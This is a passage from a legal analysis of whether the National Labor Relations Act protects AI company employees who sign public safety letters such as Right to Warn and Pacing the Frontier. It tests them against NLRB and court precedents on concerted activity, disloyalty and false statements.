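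OpenAI gave a similar reason for firing Balesni, Korbak and Wang in the fall of 2026. In a joint letter, the three said that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside organizations, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside safety auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. The letter can't have caused the firings because it came afterwards, so any claim under the Act would have to rest on what the three did before.

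### Amazon's climate campaigners

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, designers at Amazon in Seattle, helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that wanted the company to cut its carbon emissions. Thousands of their colleagues signed an open letter on the subject in 2019. Both women criticized Amazon publicly, despite a company rule restricting what employees could say about its business.

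In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two women who worked at Amazon took up the issue of its warehouse workers' safety. They offered to match donations to the warehouse workers, and a group they belonged to invited office staff to an online event where warehouse workers would describe their conditions. Amazon fired both women that month and said they had repeatedly violated internal policies.

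The NLRB's Seattle office found merit in their case in April 2021, and Amazon settled that September, just before a hearing. It agreed to pay the two women their lost wages and to post notices that it could not fire employees for organizing.

This is probably the best outcome of the four for the workers, but it gives little support to the idea that the Act protects climate campaigning. By the time Amazon fired them, Cunningham and Costa were also campaigning about infection risks for its warehouse workers. That is a conventional subject under the Act, and *Eastex* had long established that employees may support other workers, so the merit finding could have rested on the warehouse campaign alone.

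It does suggest that a group known for a broad cause can still win support from prosecutors when it takes up a workplace problem. An AI safety group might be in a similar position if it campaigned for better conditions for the contractors who read violent material to train the company's models. But the company could say it fired the group's members for their statements about extinction.

### Google and Project Nimbus

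In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Workers fired by Google said the system was being put to lethal use in the Gaza war, which Google denied, according to Claims Journal. They said Google had fired about fifty people or put them on leave.

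Their charge, filed on April 29, described the protest as peaceful, non-disruptive and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". Their case depends on that connection, because a protest only about how Israel used Google's technology would have the same weakness as a letter only about what an AI model might do to the public. The sit-ins also raise a question about the method of protest, which signers of an open letter wouldn't face.

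In May 2026, more than two years later, the NLRB's docket for the charge, *Google, LLC*, still listed the case as open and contained only the charge itself. A decision usually takes a few months at most, and no later decision appears to be public. Another worker filed a charge against Google with the same New York office in June 2024, alleging retaliation and unlawful rules, and its docket shows no progress either.

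The delay may have hurt the workers' chances as well as their finances. When they filed, the General Counsel was Abruzzo, whose office had brought the complaint against SpaceX. Carey, who now makes the decision, takes a much narrower view of political protest.

### Little precedent, and some recent losses

NLRB prosecutors found merit in the SpaceX and Amazon cases and, eventually, in all five of the Google firings from 2019, so the agency has sometimes taken up protests by well-paid technology workers. But each of those cases ended before a judge or the Board could rule on the protest. X, Musk's social media company, also settled before a ruling with an employee it had fired over posts about its return-to-office policy, even though that dispute was plainly about an ordinary working condition.

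A company that settles avoids embarrassing testimony and the risk of a bad precedent, and the fired engineer gets money years sooner. Google's chief legal officer, for example, was due to testify in the 2021 trial. But a settlement leaves the legal question undecided, so the next group of protesters has to argue it from the beginning.

These four disputes alone make the law look more open than it is, because two decisions from the summer of 2026 went against protesters on the question of mutual aid. One is the July 10 advice memo on Microsoft. Two employees had organized a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser at the company's headquarters after a petition asking Microsoft to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Security staff told them to move to nearby public property, and Microsoft fired them after they went ahead on its campus.

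The petition did include a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees. But the petition was months old, and the invitation to the protest linked to it only indirectly. The Division of Advice concluded that this was not enough to make improving employees' situation "an objective" of the protest, according to National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a “Workplace” Protest?*. Under the test it applied, working conditions don't have to be the protest's main objective, but they do have to be a real one. AI staff with a workplace demand would therefore be safer including it in the letter itself than relying on an earlier document.

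The lawyers also rejected the Microsoft workers' financial argument that the company's ties to Israel could damage its reputation, and therefore its profits and their pay. Staff at an AI lab often own valuable stock, and could similarly argue that a disaster caused by their company's model would make that stock worthless. In their memo, the lawyers treated this kind of reasoning as too indirect.

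The Division of Advice considered efforts to change the direction of a business or influence a product to be outside the Act, even if they might also affect the company's finances, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Division of Advice*. This is its most damaging point for AI warnings, because a letter asking a lab to delay a model or stop building superintelligence is an effort to influence a product. Publishing the letter online would not avoid this problem, since the reasoning did not depend on where the protest took place.

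The memo indicates how Carey is likely to handle similar charges, as Decker (2026) noted in OnLabor's *September 4, 2026*. It also said that she disagrees with the Board's 2024 *Home Depot* decision and will ask the Board to overturn it. Workers can't rely on Ohr's 2021 memo to counter her position, because the agency rescinded it in February 2025, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*.

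The other loss carries more weight because it came from the Board. In August 2026 the Board held that Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, could lawfully stop employees from wearing "Black Lives Matter" at work. It ruled this way because the General Counsel had not shown that they wore the slogan to improve their terms of employment, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing ‘Black Lives Matter’* (2026). In an open letter, unlike in a slogan on clothing, employees have room to explain what the subject has to do with their jobs.

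## Applying the test to the Right to Warn letter and Pacing the Frontier

The 2024 Right to Warn letter raised the possibility of human extinction, but all its requests concerned how AI companies treat people who speak up. Pacing the Frontier, signed by more than a thousand people two years later, asked the US government for help and didn't mention the signers' own jobs. The National Labor Relations Act therefore probably protects the first letter better than the second, although most people who signed the second were in less danger of being fired for it.

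### Who signed the Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on June 4, 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Only five were current employees. Four of them worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Two of the eight former employees were also anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

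The group formed after Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million of his stock by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

The five current employees had the most to lose, but the Act might not have covered them all. Nanda leads a research team at DeepMind, so Google could have argued that he was a supervisor and therefore not covered. The Act also doesn't cover DeepMind staff who work in London. The four anonymous OpenAI employees would probably have had the best claims if the company had identified and fired them, unless they led teams too.

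No company could fire the eight who had left, but another company could have refused to hire them. The Act covers that too, as the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held in *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008). This was the appeal in the school bus case that Meisburg later used to explain his direct-link test. A company called Five Star had turned down eleven drivers, and its president admitted that it did so only because they had written to a school district criticizing the company. Five Star argued that the drivers weren't its employees when they wrote, since they worked for a competitor. The court rejected this because the Act's definition of "employee" isn't limited to the employees of one employer. So an AI lab that rejects an applicant for signing a protected letter about another lab violates the Act.

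### The dangers and the four requests

The signers warned that AI could deepen inequality, enable manipulation and misinformation, and escape human control, which they thought could lead to human extinction. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about these risks that outsiders don't, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

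They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", such as stock that somebody has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous process for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
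3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try that first.

The ban on non-disparagement terms is plainly about employment, because it concerns the contracts staff must sign and the stock they receive as pay. Companies usually present these agreements to people who are leaving, but every current employee will leave someday and has an interest in the terms. The newsletter Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group offered few specific allegations, and suggested this was because they had signed agreements restricting their speech as a condition of working at the company. A rule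 that people must accept to get or keep a job is clearly a condition of employment. The Board has also ruled on such terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it held that overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement provisions interfere with employees' rights under the Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2024).

The signers weakened this request somewhat by limiting it to "risk-related concerns". *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by the signer William Saunders, quotes a version without those words. That version would also stop companies from banning criticism of pay or managers, so it would be easier to defend as labor activity.

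An anonymous reporting process resembles a grievance procedure, which unions routinely bargain for. Saunders's reason for anonymity also concerns employees, since reports should be anonymous "so that the employee can be protected from retaliation". OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter partly by pointing to an anonymous hotline available to staff since April 2024, according to AIWI. The hotline wouldn't have defeated a claim under the Act, just as the machinists in *Washington Aluminum* kept their protection even though the company was already repairing the furnace.

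But grievance procedures normally deal with what an employer has done to its employees, while the signers wanted a channel for reports about what AI systems might do to other people. In Saunders's example of a good process, each report goes simultaneously to every member of the company's board, a government body with technical expertise and, where relevant, a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission. Much of this looks more like public oversight of the company than personnel policy.

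The request for a "culture of open criticism" is the vaguest of the four, and by itself it might mean only that executives should take criticism well. But the signers also wanted companies to allow public criticism, and a rule about what employees may say is a working condition if the company disciplines people for breaking it. Most of Saunders's examples of bad behavior involve discipline. In one, a company invites staff to post honestly about its safety work and then quietly reprimands those who post anything negative. In another, a company fires an employee for a paper that criticizes the AI industry using only public information.

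The request about going public concerns discipline most directly. Saunders illustrates it with steps like those in a union contract. An employee, Eve, reports a concern through the anonymous process. Company policy gives managers 30 days to say how they will address it, but they don't respond, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible.

The Act could protect employees who ask for this promise even if it wouldn't protect Eve's conversation with the reporter. A company would object that nobody has a right to leak its secrets, and Saunders does apply the request to all confidential information related to a concern, including intellectual property. But asking for permission to disclose information is different from disclosing it. A union's request for a 50% raise is protected even if the raise would bankrupt the company.

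### Why the letter is stronger than its subject suggests

The signers addressed all four requests to AI companies, including their own employers, and the companies could have granted them by changing contracts, reporting procedures and disciplinary rules. The signers didn't ask any company to delay a model, abandon a product or turn down a customer. This helps their claim to protection a lot, because in their 2026 memo on Microsoft, the NLRB's lawyers treated efforts to influence a product as outside the Act.

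Only one short paragraph of the letter describes the dangers of AI, while the four requests take up nearly half of the text. The signers also wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", which is a concern about their own situation. Platformer complained that the letter was thin on specific dangers, which may have been a fair journalistic criticism, but that thinness probably helps the signers' case under labor law.

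The school bus case shows how the Board might treat letters that mix subjects. Fifteen drivers wrote to the district after a union meeting about Five Star, a nonunion company that had bid nearly $300,000 less than the existing contract. The Board considered the eleven rejected applicants individually. It ruled for six because their letters were primarily about shared employment concerns, even though some also mentioned children's safety. It ruled against the other five because their letters either didn't raise such concerns or primarily disparaged the company.

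The First Circuit upheld the result for the six but called the case close. It noted that all fifteen drivers had listed work-related concerns such as wages and benefits. Mentioning working conditions was therefore not enough by itself, but drivers whose letters were mainly about working conditions didn't lose protection by adding a broader concern. If the Board judged the Right to Warn letter by what its signers asked for, the letter would have a fairly good chance of protection under this approach.

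### The requests as means to a public end

An employer would answer that the signers wanted the protections in the four principles only so that they could monitor AI companies and warn the public. The signers' own reasoning supports this, since they wrote that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable to the public.

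The limits the signers put on their requests also help the employer's case. All four requests cover only risk-related concerns or information, and Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. The requests would do almost nothing for an engineer who wanted to complain about unpaid overtime.

One of Saunders's examples is even more awkward. He imagines an employee, Eve, misusing a policy of open criticism by posting negative comments about her manager that have nothing to do with the systems she develops. But complaints about managers are common in NLRB cases. A company's lawyer could quote this example to argue that the signers didn't want to help employees as employees, and even considered ordinary workplace complaints an abuse. The example should carry limited weight, since only one of the thirteen signers wrote the commentary.

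The patient-care cases support the same conclusion. If the two employees in *Orchard Park* had asked the nursing home for an anonymous hotline instead of calling the state's, the Board might have said that the hotline was for the residents' benefit rather than the employees'.

However, the test is objective, so a limit on when a company can fire people is still a workplace rule even if staff want it for the public's sake. This argument seems good for the requests about contract terms and retaliation. It is weaker for the anonymous process, because a channel to regulators and outside experts would greatly benefit the public even if no employee had reason to fear reprisal.

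If OpenAI had identified and fired one of its four employees who signed Right to Warn anonymously in 2024, the NLRB's prosecutors might well have taken up the case, since they had issued a complaint over the SpaceX letter that January. Employees fired over a similar letter in December 2026 could make the same legal arguments, but Carey's office might not issue a complaint.

### What Pacing the Frontier asks for

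*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, and is much shorter. The signers wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

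The signers of Pacing the Frontier did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The website listed 1,171 signers at one point, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, alongside many people with titles such as "member of technical staff". The other signers wouldn't lose any protection by signing alongside executives.

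The petition easily counts as group action. Addressing it to the government doesn't rule out protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastex* that employees may seek improvements through legislators and agencies. But those improvements must concern their situation as employees, and the text contains nothing about pay, hours, staffing, discipline or anyone's job.

A fired signer's lawyer would probably argue that *Pacing the Frontier* is about automation. Many of the signers are researchers, so slowing the automation of AI research could keep them employed for longer. But the engineer who won in *Kaiser Engineers* had lobbied Congress because he feared for his colleagues' jobs, whereas the fear stated in *Pacing the Frontier* is that AI development will outrun human control. Nothing in the statement suggests that its signers feared losing their jobs, and some of them were presumably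 trying to automate their own work as fast as they could.

The personal comments that dozens of signers added don't seem to help the case for protection much. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closer to describing a working condition when he worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. If he had added that his own team had too few people to keep up, he would have been complaining about staffing.

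The signers also had different reasons for signing. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The petition is still a group action despite such disagreement, but it is difficult to claim that the group had an unstated purpose about jobs when the text is the only thing all the signers clearly agreed on.

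*Pacing the Frontier* would very probably fail Meisburg's test, which requires a direct link to a specific employment concern. A signer might have a better chance under a broader approach, like the one Peter Ohr took as acting General Counsel in 2021, but would still need evidence from outside the petition connecting it to their working life.

### The safety of an endorsed petition

Even without legal protection, signing the petition wasn't especially dangerous at the companies that supported it, because they had little reason to fire an engineer for agreeing with their public position. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition" and noted that its chief executive had signed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the same tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape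 the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The number of people who signed Pacing the Frontier also helped protect them. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of July 28 of 546 signers at Anthropic and 350 at OpenAI. The Anthropic figure was almost 10% of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. A company can't easily fire that many people. By contrast, only four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously.

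Other employers were less welcoming. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was conspicuously missing from the list of signers' employers. SpaceX staff also have the most doubtful coverage under the Act.

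A company that endorses the petition can later change its mind. In 2027, a new chief executive might decide that the petition was a mistake and keep its signers off the leadership's favorite projects. If the Act doesn't protect the petition, it doesn't forbid this, even if the company once praised the signers. They would need a contract or another law to protect them.

An employee who goes further than the company's position, perhaps by criticizing a particular launch, also can't rely on its support for the petition. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

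Altman's remark about the wording could even hurt a signer's legal case, because a petition that a company helped write is easier to describe as the company's own lobbying. Employees can still act for mutual aid without opposing their employer; they could presumably join it in lobbying for a tariff that would save their jobs. The endorsement would also make it harder to prove that the company fired someone for signing. Jasmine Wang, for example, had signed before OpenAI fired her. No public evidence suggests that her signature was the reason, and OpenAI could point out that it had supported the petition too.

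The Right to Warn signers had better legal arguments but no such endorsement. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google did not respond to requests for comment. AIWI doesn't report that any of the seven named signers lost a job over the letter. Nanda is still at DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic.

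### One warning in three wordings

Suppose six researchers at an AI company in California test its models for dangerous knowledge of biology. None of them supervises anyone. They publish a joint letter that is accurate and reveals no secrets. The company fires all six and admits it did so because of the letter. Whether the company broke the law depends almost entirely on whether the researchers acted for mutual aid or protection, which in turn depends on what they wrote.

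This statement raises only a risk to the public: "Our company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon. We ask the company to delay the release until outside experts have tested it."

The researchers would probably lose, because they are worried about what the product could do to the public and want the company to change its plans for it. In *Damon House* (1984), which the NLRB relied on in *Orchard Park*, counselors at a drug treatment center sent a letter attacking its executive director and his impact on the adolescent residents. The Board found that the residents' living conditions were not directly related to the counselors' working conditions, so the Act didn't protect the counselors.

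If the researchers had complained to managers for months about having too little time for tests, that history could help, but the Microsoft memo suggests that they should mention it in the letter itself.

**Public risk and a hazard to staff.** The researchers keep those sentences and add: "To meet the release date, we have been checking the model's advice with live bacteria in a laboratory where the safety cabinet is broken. We have been asking for repairs since March. We also ask the company to stop this work until the cabinet is fixed."

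The researchers would probably win, because the broken cabinet endangers the researchers themselves at work, they share the problem, and their employer can fix it. The NLRB's case summaries include a close parallel, *Cincinnati, Ohio*. A school bus driver and some of her colleagues had complained to management for months about students who reportedly kicked, struck and spat at drivers. She described the hazards to a local television reporter, and the company fired her after the interview aired. The NLRB concluded that the Act protected her. The students presumably endangered other children too, but she had talked about the danger drivers faced.

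The researchers shouldn't lose their protection for warning about biological weapons, just as the six bus drivers didn't lose theirs for remarks about child safety. But it matters how much of the letter is about working conditions. In the bus case, the Board asked what each letter was primarily about. In the Microsoft memo, the agency's lawyers applied an easier standard, requiring only that improving working conditions be a real objective. Three sentences about the laboratory would meet either standard in a five-sentence letter, but might meet neither on the ninth page of a report about bioterrorism.

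**Public risk and a demand for protection from retaliation.** In this version, the laboratory is safe. The researchers add to their warning about the model: "Several of us are afraid to raise these problems. We ask the company to promise in writing that it will not fire or demote anyone, or withhold anyone's stock, for raising a safety concern."

This is the closest of the three to the Right to Warn letter, and the result is less certain. The researchers have a good argument because they are asking for a rule about discipline and pay before the company has punished anyone. The company would reply that they want the rule only so they can warn the public about its product. If Carey let the case go forward, a judge could reasonably accept either argument, though the researchers' seems somewhat better.

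Staff could improve their chances of protection by asking for a promise that covers anyone who raises a concern "about safety or working conditions." The promise would then also help an employee with a complaint about overtime, so it would be harder to claim that it was only a tool for warning the public. The Right to Warn letter instead limited each request to risk.

In both of the longer versions, the company might say it fired the researchers only for the sentences about biological weapons. *Eastex* left that defense open. But in the bus case, the Board and the First Circuit judged each driver's letter as a whole, and Five Star could not defend its refusal to hire the six drivers by pointing to what they had written about children.

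Few AI researchers face a physical hazard at work, such as a broken safety cabinet, and a group that invented one could lose its protection. Fear of reprisal is probably much more common, so most staff who want to warn the public could honestly ask for protection from retaliation.

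## When public criticism or protest loses protection

Employees who act together for mutual aid can still lose the Act's protection because of what they say about their employer or how they protest. Since 1953 the Supreme Court has treated serious disloyalty as "cause" for firing, which rules out reinstatement. This is a particular problem for AI staff, because a public warning about a product is close to the kind of speech the Court considered disloyal.

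### The television technicians in Charlotte

In 1949 the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company ran the only television service in Charlotte, North Carolina. The union for its 22 technicians wanted an outside arbitrator to be able to review firings. When talks broke down in July, the technicians picketed in their free time, with signs and handbills that accused the company of treating them unfairly. The company kept paying them, and nobody objected to the picketing.

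On August 24 several technicians began handing out a different handbill, headed "Is Charlotte a second-class city?" They complained that the station showed only filmed programs, some perhaps five years old, and lacked the equipment to broadcast local ball games. They signed it "WBT Technicians" and didn't mention the union or the dispute. They distributed copies in restaurants, barber shops and buses, and mailed some to local businessmen. The television service was six weeks old and losing about $10,000 a month. The company fired ten technicians. The Board ordered the company to take back one, who had no part in the handbill, but ruled against the other nine.

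In *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229*, usually called *Jefferson Standard*, Justice Burton (1953) upheld the Board's ruling, writing that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge of an employee than disloyalty to his employer". He stressed that the technicians' handbill did not mention wages, hours or working conditions, attacked policies that were management's responsibility, and did not ask the public for support. The technicians were in a labor dispute at the time, but this didn't protect them because they had kept it separate from the handbill. They also lost despite the Board's finding that the handbill contained no willful misrepresentation.

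Burton described the handbill as an attack that purported to be "in the interest of the public rather than in that of the employees". Many AI researchers would proudly describe their own warnings that way, but under *Jefferson Standard* that weighs against protecting them.

Justice Frankfurter, one of three dissenters, warned that relying on ideas as imprecise as "loyalty" would leave too much to the individual judgment of Board members and judges and cause needless litigation. Courts still disagree about what the decision means.

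### The Board's two requirements

The Board later turned *Jefferson Standard* into a test with two requirements. Employees who appeal to the public keep their protection if:

1. their statement indicates that it is related to an ongoing dispute between employees and employers, and
2. it is not "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" as to lose the Act's protection.

Judge Srinivasan (2016) explained in *DIRECTV, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* that a criticism's link to the labor dispute has to be apparent to the audience, because people who know it comes from one side of the dispute will read it more skeptically.

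The Board accepts that employees' public criticism of their employer is often disloyal to some degree. It withdraws protection only if the criticism is "flagrantly disloyal, wholly incommensurate with any grievances" the employees might have. Even a call for a boycott can be protected. In a 1992 case about the food company Hormel, the D.C. Circuit held that an employee could support a consumer boycott of the company's products during a labor dispute, but not after the dispute had ended.

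### Satellite installers and sick sandwich makers

In Orlando, Florida, the contractor MasTec installed satellite television receivers for DirecTV. In 2006 DirecTV began charging MasTec $5 for each receiver that its technicians didn't connect to a phone line, and MasTec passed the charge on to technicians who connected fewer than half of their receivers. The receivers worked without a phone line, and many customers didn't want the connection. Managers told the technicians to tell customers "whatever you have to tell them", and one manager joked that they could say the receiver would blow up.

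The technicians complained to managers and protested in the company's parking lot for two days. Then more than twenty of them drove to a local television station, where they told a reporter that they had to lie to customers or lose money. DirecTV told MasTec that it didn't want these technicians in customers' homes, and MasTec fired nearly all of them.

The Board ruled for the technicians in 2011, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision by two votes to one. Srinivasan accepted the Board's view that the interview was directly related to the pay dispute, even though it also exposed how the companies misled customers. The technicians had tried to settle the dispute with managers first, and there was no evidence that they wanted customers to cancel their service.

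The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about MikLin Enterprises, which owned ten Jimmy John's sandwich shops around Minneapolis. Workers trying to organize a union there wanted paid sick leave. In March 2011, during flu season, they put up posters across the city with two identical pictures of a sandwich, one labeled as made by a healthy employee and the other as made by a sick one. Underneath, they wrote that Jimmy John's workers got no paid sick days and couldn't even call in sick. The company fired six workers and gave three others written warnings. The Board ruled for the workers, but on appeal, eight of the ten judges sided with the company on the firings.

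Judge Loken (2017), in *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, wrote for six of the eight judges. He accepted that the posters were related to a labor dispute, but didn't think this was enough to protect the workers. He thought the Board was wrong to require proof that they had a malicious motive, and should have considered whether their methods were "reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation and reduce its income".

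Loken also distinguished between attacking an employer's labor practices and attacking its product. Customers who stay away because a company treats its workers badly will come back when the dispute ends, but those who think its food is contaminated may not, which hurts the other employees as well as the owner.

### Why the courts differ on intent

The disagreement comes partly from one sentence near the end of *Jefferson Standard*. Burton wrote that even if the handbill were concerted activity under Section 7, the "means used by the technicians" would have cost them its protection. Srinivasan took this to mean that the handbill would have lost protection anyway because the technicians had left the dispute out of it. On that reading, the Supreme Court never decided how much disloyalty is protected when employees do mention their dispute, so the Board was free to consider what the employees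 intended. Loken thought the sentence settled the question, and that a damaging enough attack on a product loses protection whether or not the employees mention a dispute.

The courts also faced different questions. MasTec and DirecTV had accepted the Board's legal standard and argued only that the Board had applied it badly. The NLRB's *Brief for the National Labor Relations Board in Opposition* (2017) argued that the decisions did not really conflict, because both courts considered intent relevant. The Board had treated the lack of any intent to harm as one factor among several in the MasTec case, but the Eighth Circuit thought the Board had treated it as decisive in the sandwich case. The Supreme Court declined to hear MasTec's appeal in October 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *MasTec Advanced Technologies v. National Labor Relations Board* (2017).

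The difference still matters in practice, because a group that sincerely wants to protect the public and has no wish to damage its employer would do much better before a court that gives weight to intent. The MikLin workers were not such a group in the view of two of the eight judges who sided with the company. Those two thought the workers lost even under the Board's standard, because their timing and false statements showed they meant to hurt the business.

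Staff may not get to choose the court, because a company that loses before the Board can seek review in any circuit where it does business. An AI company with customers in Minnesota could go to the Eighth Circuit. Srinivasan also deferred heavily to the Board, which courts no longer have to do when they interpret the Act. The Board's new majority could also adopt Loken's reading itself.

### Warnings about the employer's own product

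Staff who write that their employer's model endangers the public are criticizing its product. They therefore need to link the criticism to their working conditions, both to show that they acted for mutual aid or protection and to show readers that the criticism is part of a labor dispute.

A history of complaints inside the company may help only to show mutual aid. Outside readers wouldn't know about it, so a letter solely about the model's dangers would look to them like the Charlotte handbill. This is another reason for a team to describe its dispute in the letter.

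In the Eighth Circuit, even that might not be enough. Saying that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is more alarming than saying that a sandwich has flu germs on it, and the public's fear wouldn't disappear if the company hired more testers. The letter about live bacteria and a broken safety cabinet, for example, has a clear link to working conditions, but a court that followed Loken could still treat the letter's sentences about biological weapons as an attack on the product.

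Some AI companies would have more trouble than a sandwich shop calling employees' warnings disloyal, because they issue similar warnings themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Pacing the Frontier, so neither could easily call an engineer disloyal for repeating its warning. This helps people who warn about the technology in general, as the Right to Warn signers did, much more than people who write that their own company's safety tests are a sham.

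Seniority and timing can also count against employees who issue a warning. In the *Endicott* case in 2006, the D.C. Circuit ruled against an employee who had told a reporter that layoffs left "gaping holes" in the business, and later wrote online that its managers were ruining it. The court gave weight to his experience as an insider and to the company's struggle to get going under new management. The sandwich workers' choice of flu season hurt them for a similar reason. A senior safety researcher is also an experienced insider, and a company could describe the weeks before almost any major launch as a critical time, even though a warning about a model's release is most useful before the release.

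The best precedent for AI staff is probably the Orlando case, because the technicians' complaint about their pay was also a complaint about what the company made them tell customers. Suppose an AI company cuts its evaluators' bonuses whenever their tests delay a launch, and managers press them to approve models. If the evaluators said publicly that they lose money unless they sign off on unfinished tests, they would embarrass the company badly, but outsiders could see that they were describing their own pay and duties.

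Staff would also have a stronger case for protection if they raised the problem with managers first and told the public what they want changed. The Minneapolis workers first put up a version of their poster inside the shops that asked readers to help them win paid sick days. In the public version, they replaced this with the owner's phone number and a request to tell him that customers wanted healthy workers making their food, which made the poster easier to read as a health warning.

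### Predictions and false statements

A statement is "maliciously untrue" only if the employees knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The standard comes from libel law. A statement that is merely inaccurate or misleading does not meet it.

This helped the Orlando technicians. They didn't explain on air that the $5 charge applied only to people who connected fewer than half of their receivers, and one repeated the manager's remark about receivers blowing up without saying that it was a joke. The Board considered these statements incomplete but not malicious, and the court accepted that. But Srinivasan added that the Board might have been justified in deciding the other way about the joke, and the dissenting judge thought the technicians had lied. An AI researcher who quotes an executive's joke about the end of the world would be safer saying that it was a joke.

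Forecasts are fairly safe under this standard. If the signers of a letter put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10%, nobody can prove them wrong today. The company would have to show that they didn't believe the number or had recklessly ignored reasons to doubt it. A sincere estimate isn't malicious just because most experts would give a much lower one.

The sandwich case partly supports this. The shops had served more than six million sandwiches in ten years, and the state health department had investigated them for food-borne illness only twice. The administrative law judge thought one could call the risk to customers "infinitesimal". He still found it at least arguable that the sick leave policy increased the risk, and ruled that the posters weren't maliciously untrue.

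But Loken used the judge's remark about the tiny risk against the workers, and called their claims "materially false and misleading". He objected in particular to the line about not being able to call in sick, which the administrative law judge had excused as hyperbole. Workers could call in sick, but the company could discipline them if they didn't find a replacement. An AI company could similarly point out that millions of people have used its models without a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than the shops' record, because a more capable model could be dangerous even if existing ones are safe, but a judge might still find it persuasive.

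Signers take a bigger risk when they state facts about the present or the past than when they make a prediction such as "This model could help terrorists." The company can check a claim such as "The company's own tests showed that this model can design a pathogen" against its records. If the signers leave out a later, better test that they know gave the opposite result, the Board could find that they deliberately misled the public. They would be safer saying what an estimate is based on and how uncertain it is, although confidentiality rules may limit how much evidence they can give.

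Employees are more likely to lose protection for an honest mistake in the Eighth Circuit. In an earlier case about a nurse who criticized her hospital's patient care, that court held that an employee loses protection when she "falsely and publicly disparages her employer", and rejected the argument that the falsehood must be malicious. Even accurate criticism can lose protection in any circuit, as the Charlotte technicians' criticism did.

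### Walking out or refusing a project

Of the more forceful kinds of protest, a full walkout has the clearest protection. Employees can leave together without first making a demand, as in *Washington Aluminum*, though their purpose must be mutual aid or protection. A company can't fire lawful strikers, but it can hire permanent replacements for them unless they are striking over an unfair labor practice. A series of short walkouts is riskier, because the Board doesn't protect "intermittent" strikes. It has never said how many walkouts are too many, but in a 1975 case it decided that two walkouts, totaling two days' absence, were not.

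Many AI staff might prefer to refuse only some of their work. For example, engineers might keep improving a chatbot but decline to work on a military contract or on automating AI research. The Act generally does not protect this. In a footnote to *Jefferson Standard*, Burton quoted an appeals court's view that an employee "can not work and strike at the same time". People who stay on the payroll may not refuse their work "openly or secretly", so the Act generally does not protect a researcher who quietly does a bad job on a project she objects to either.

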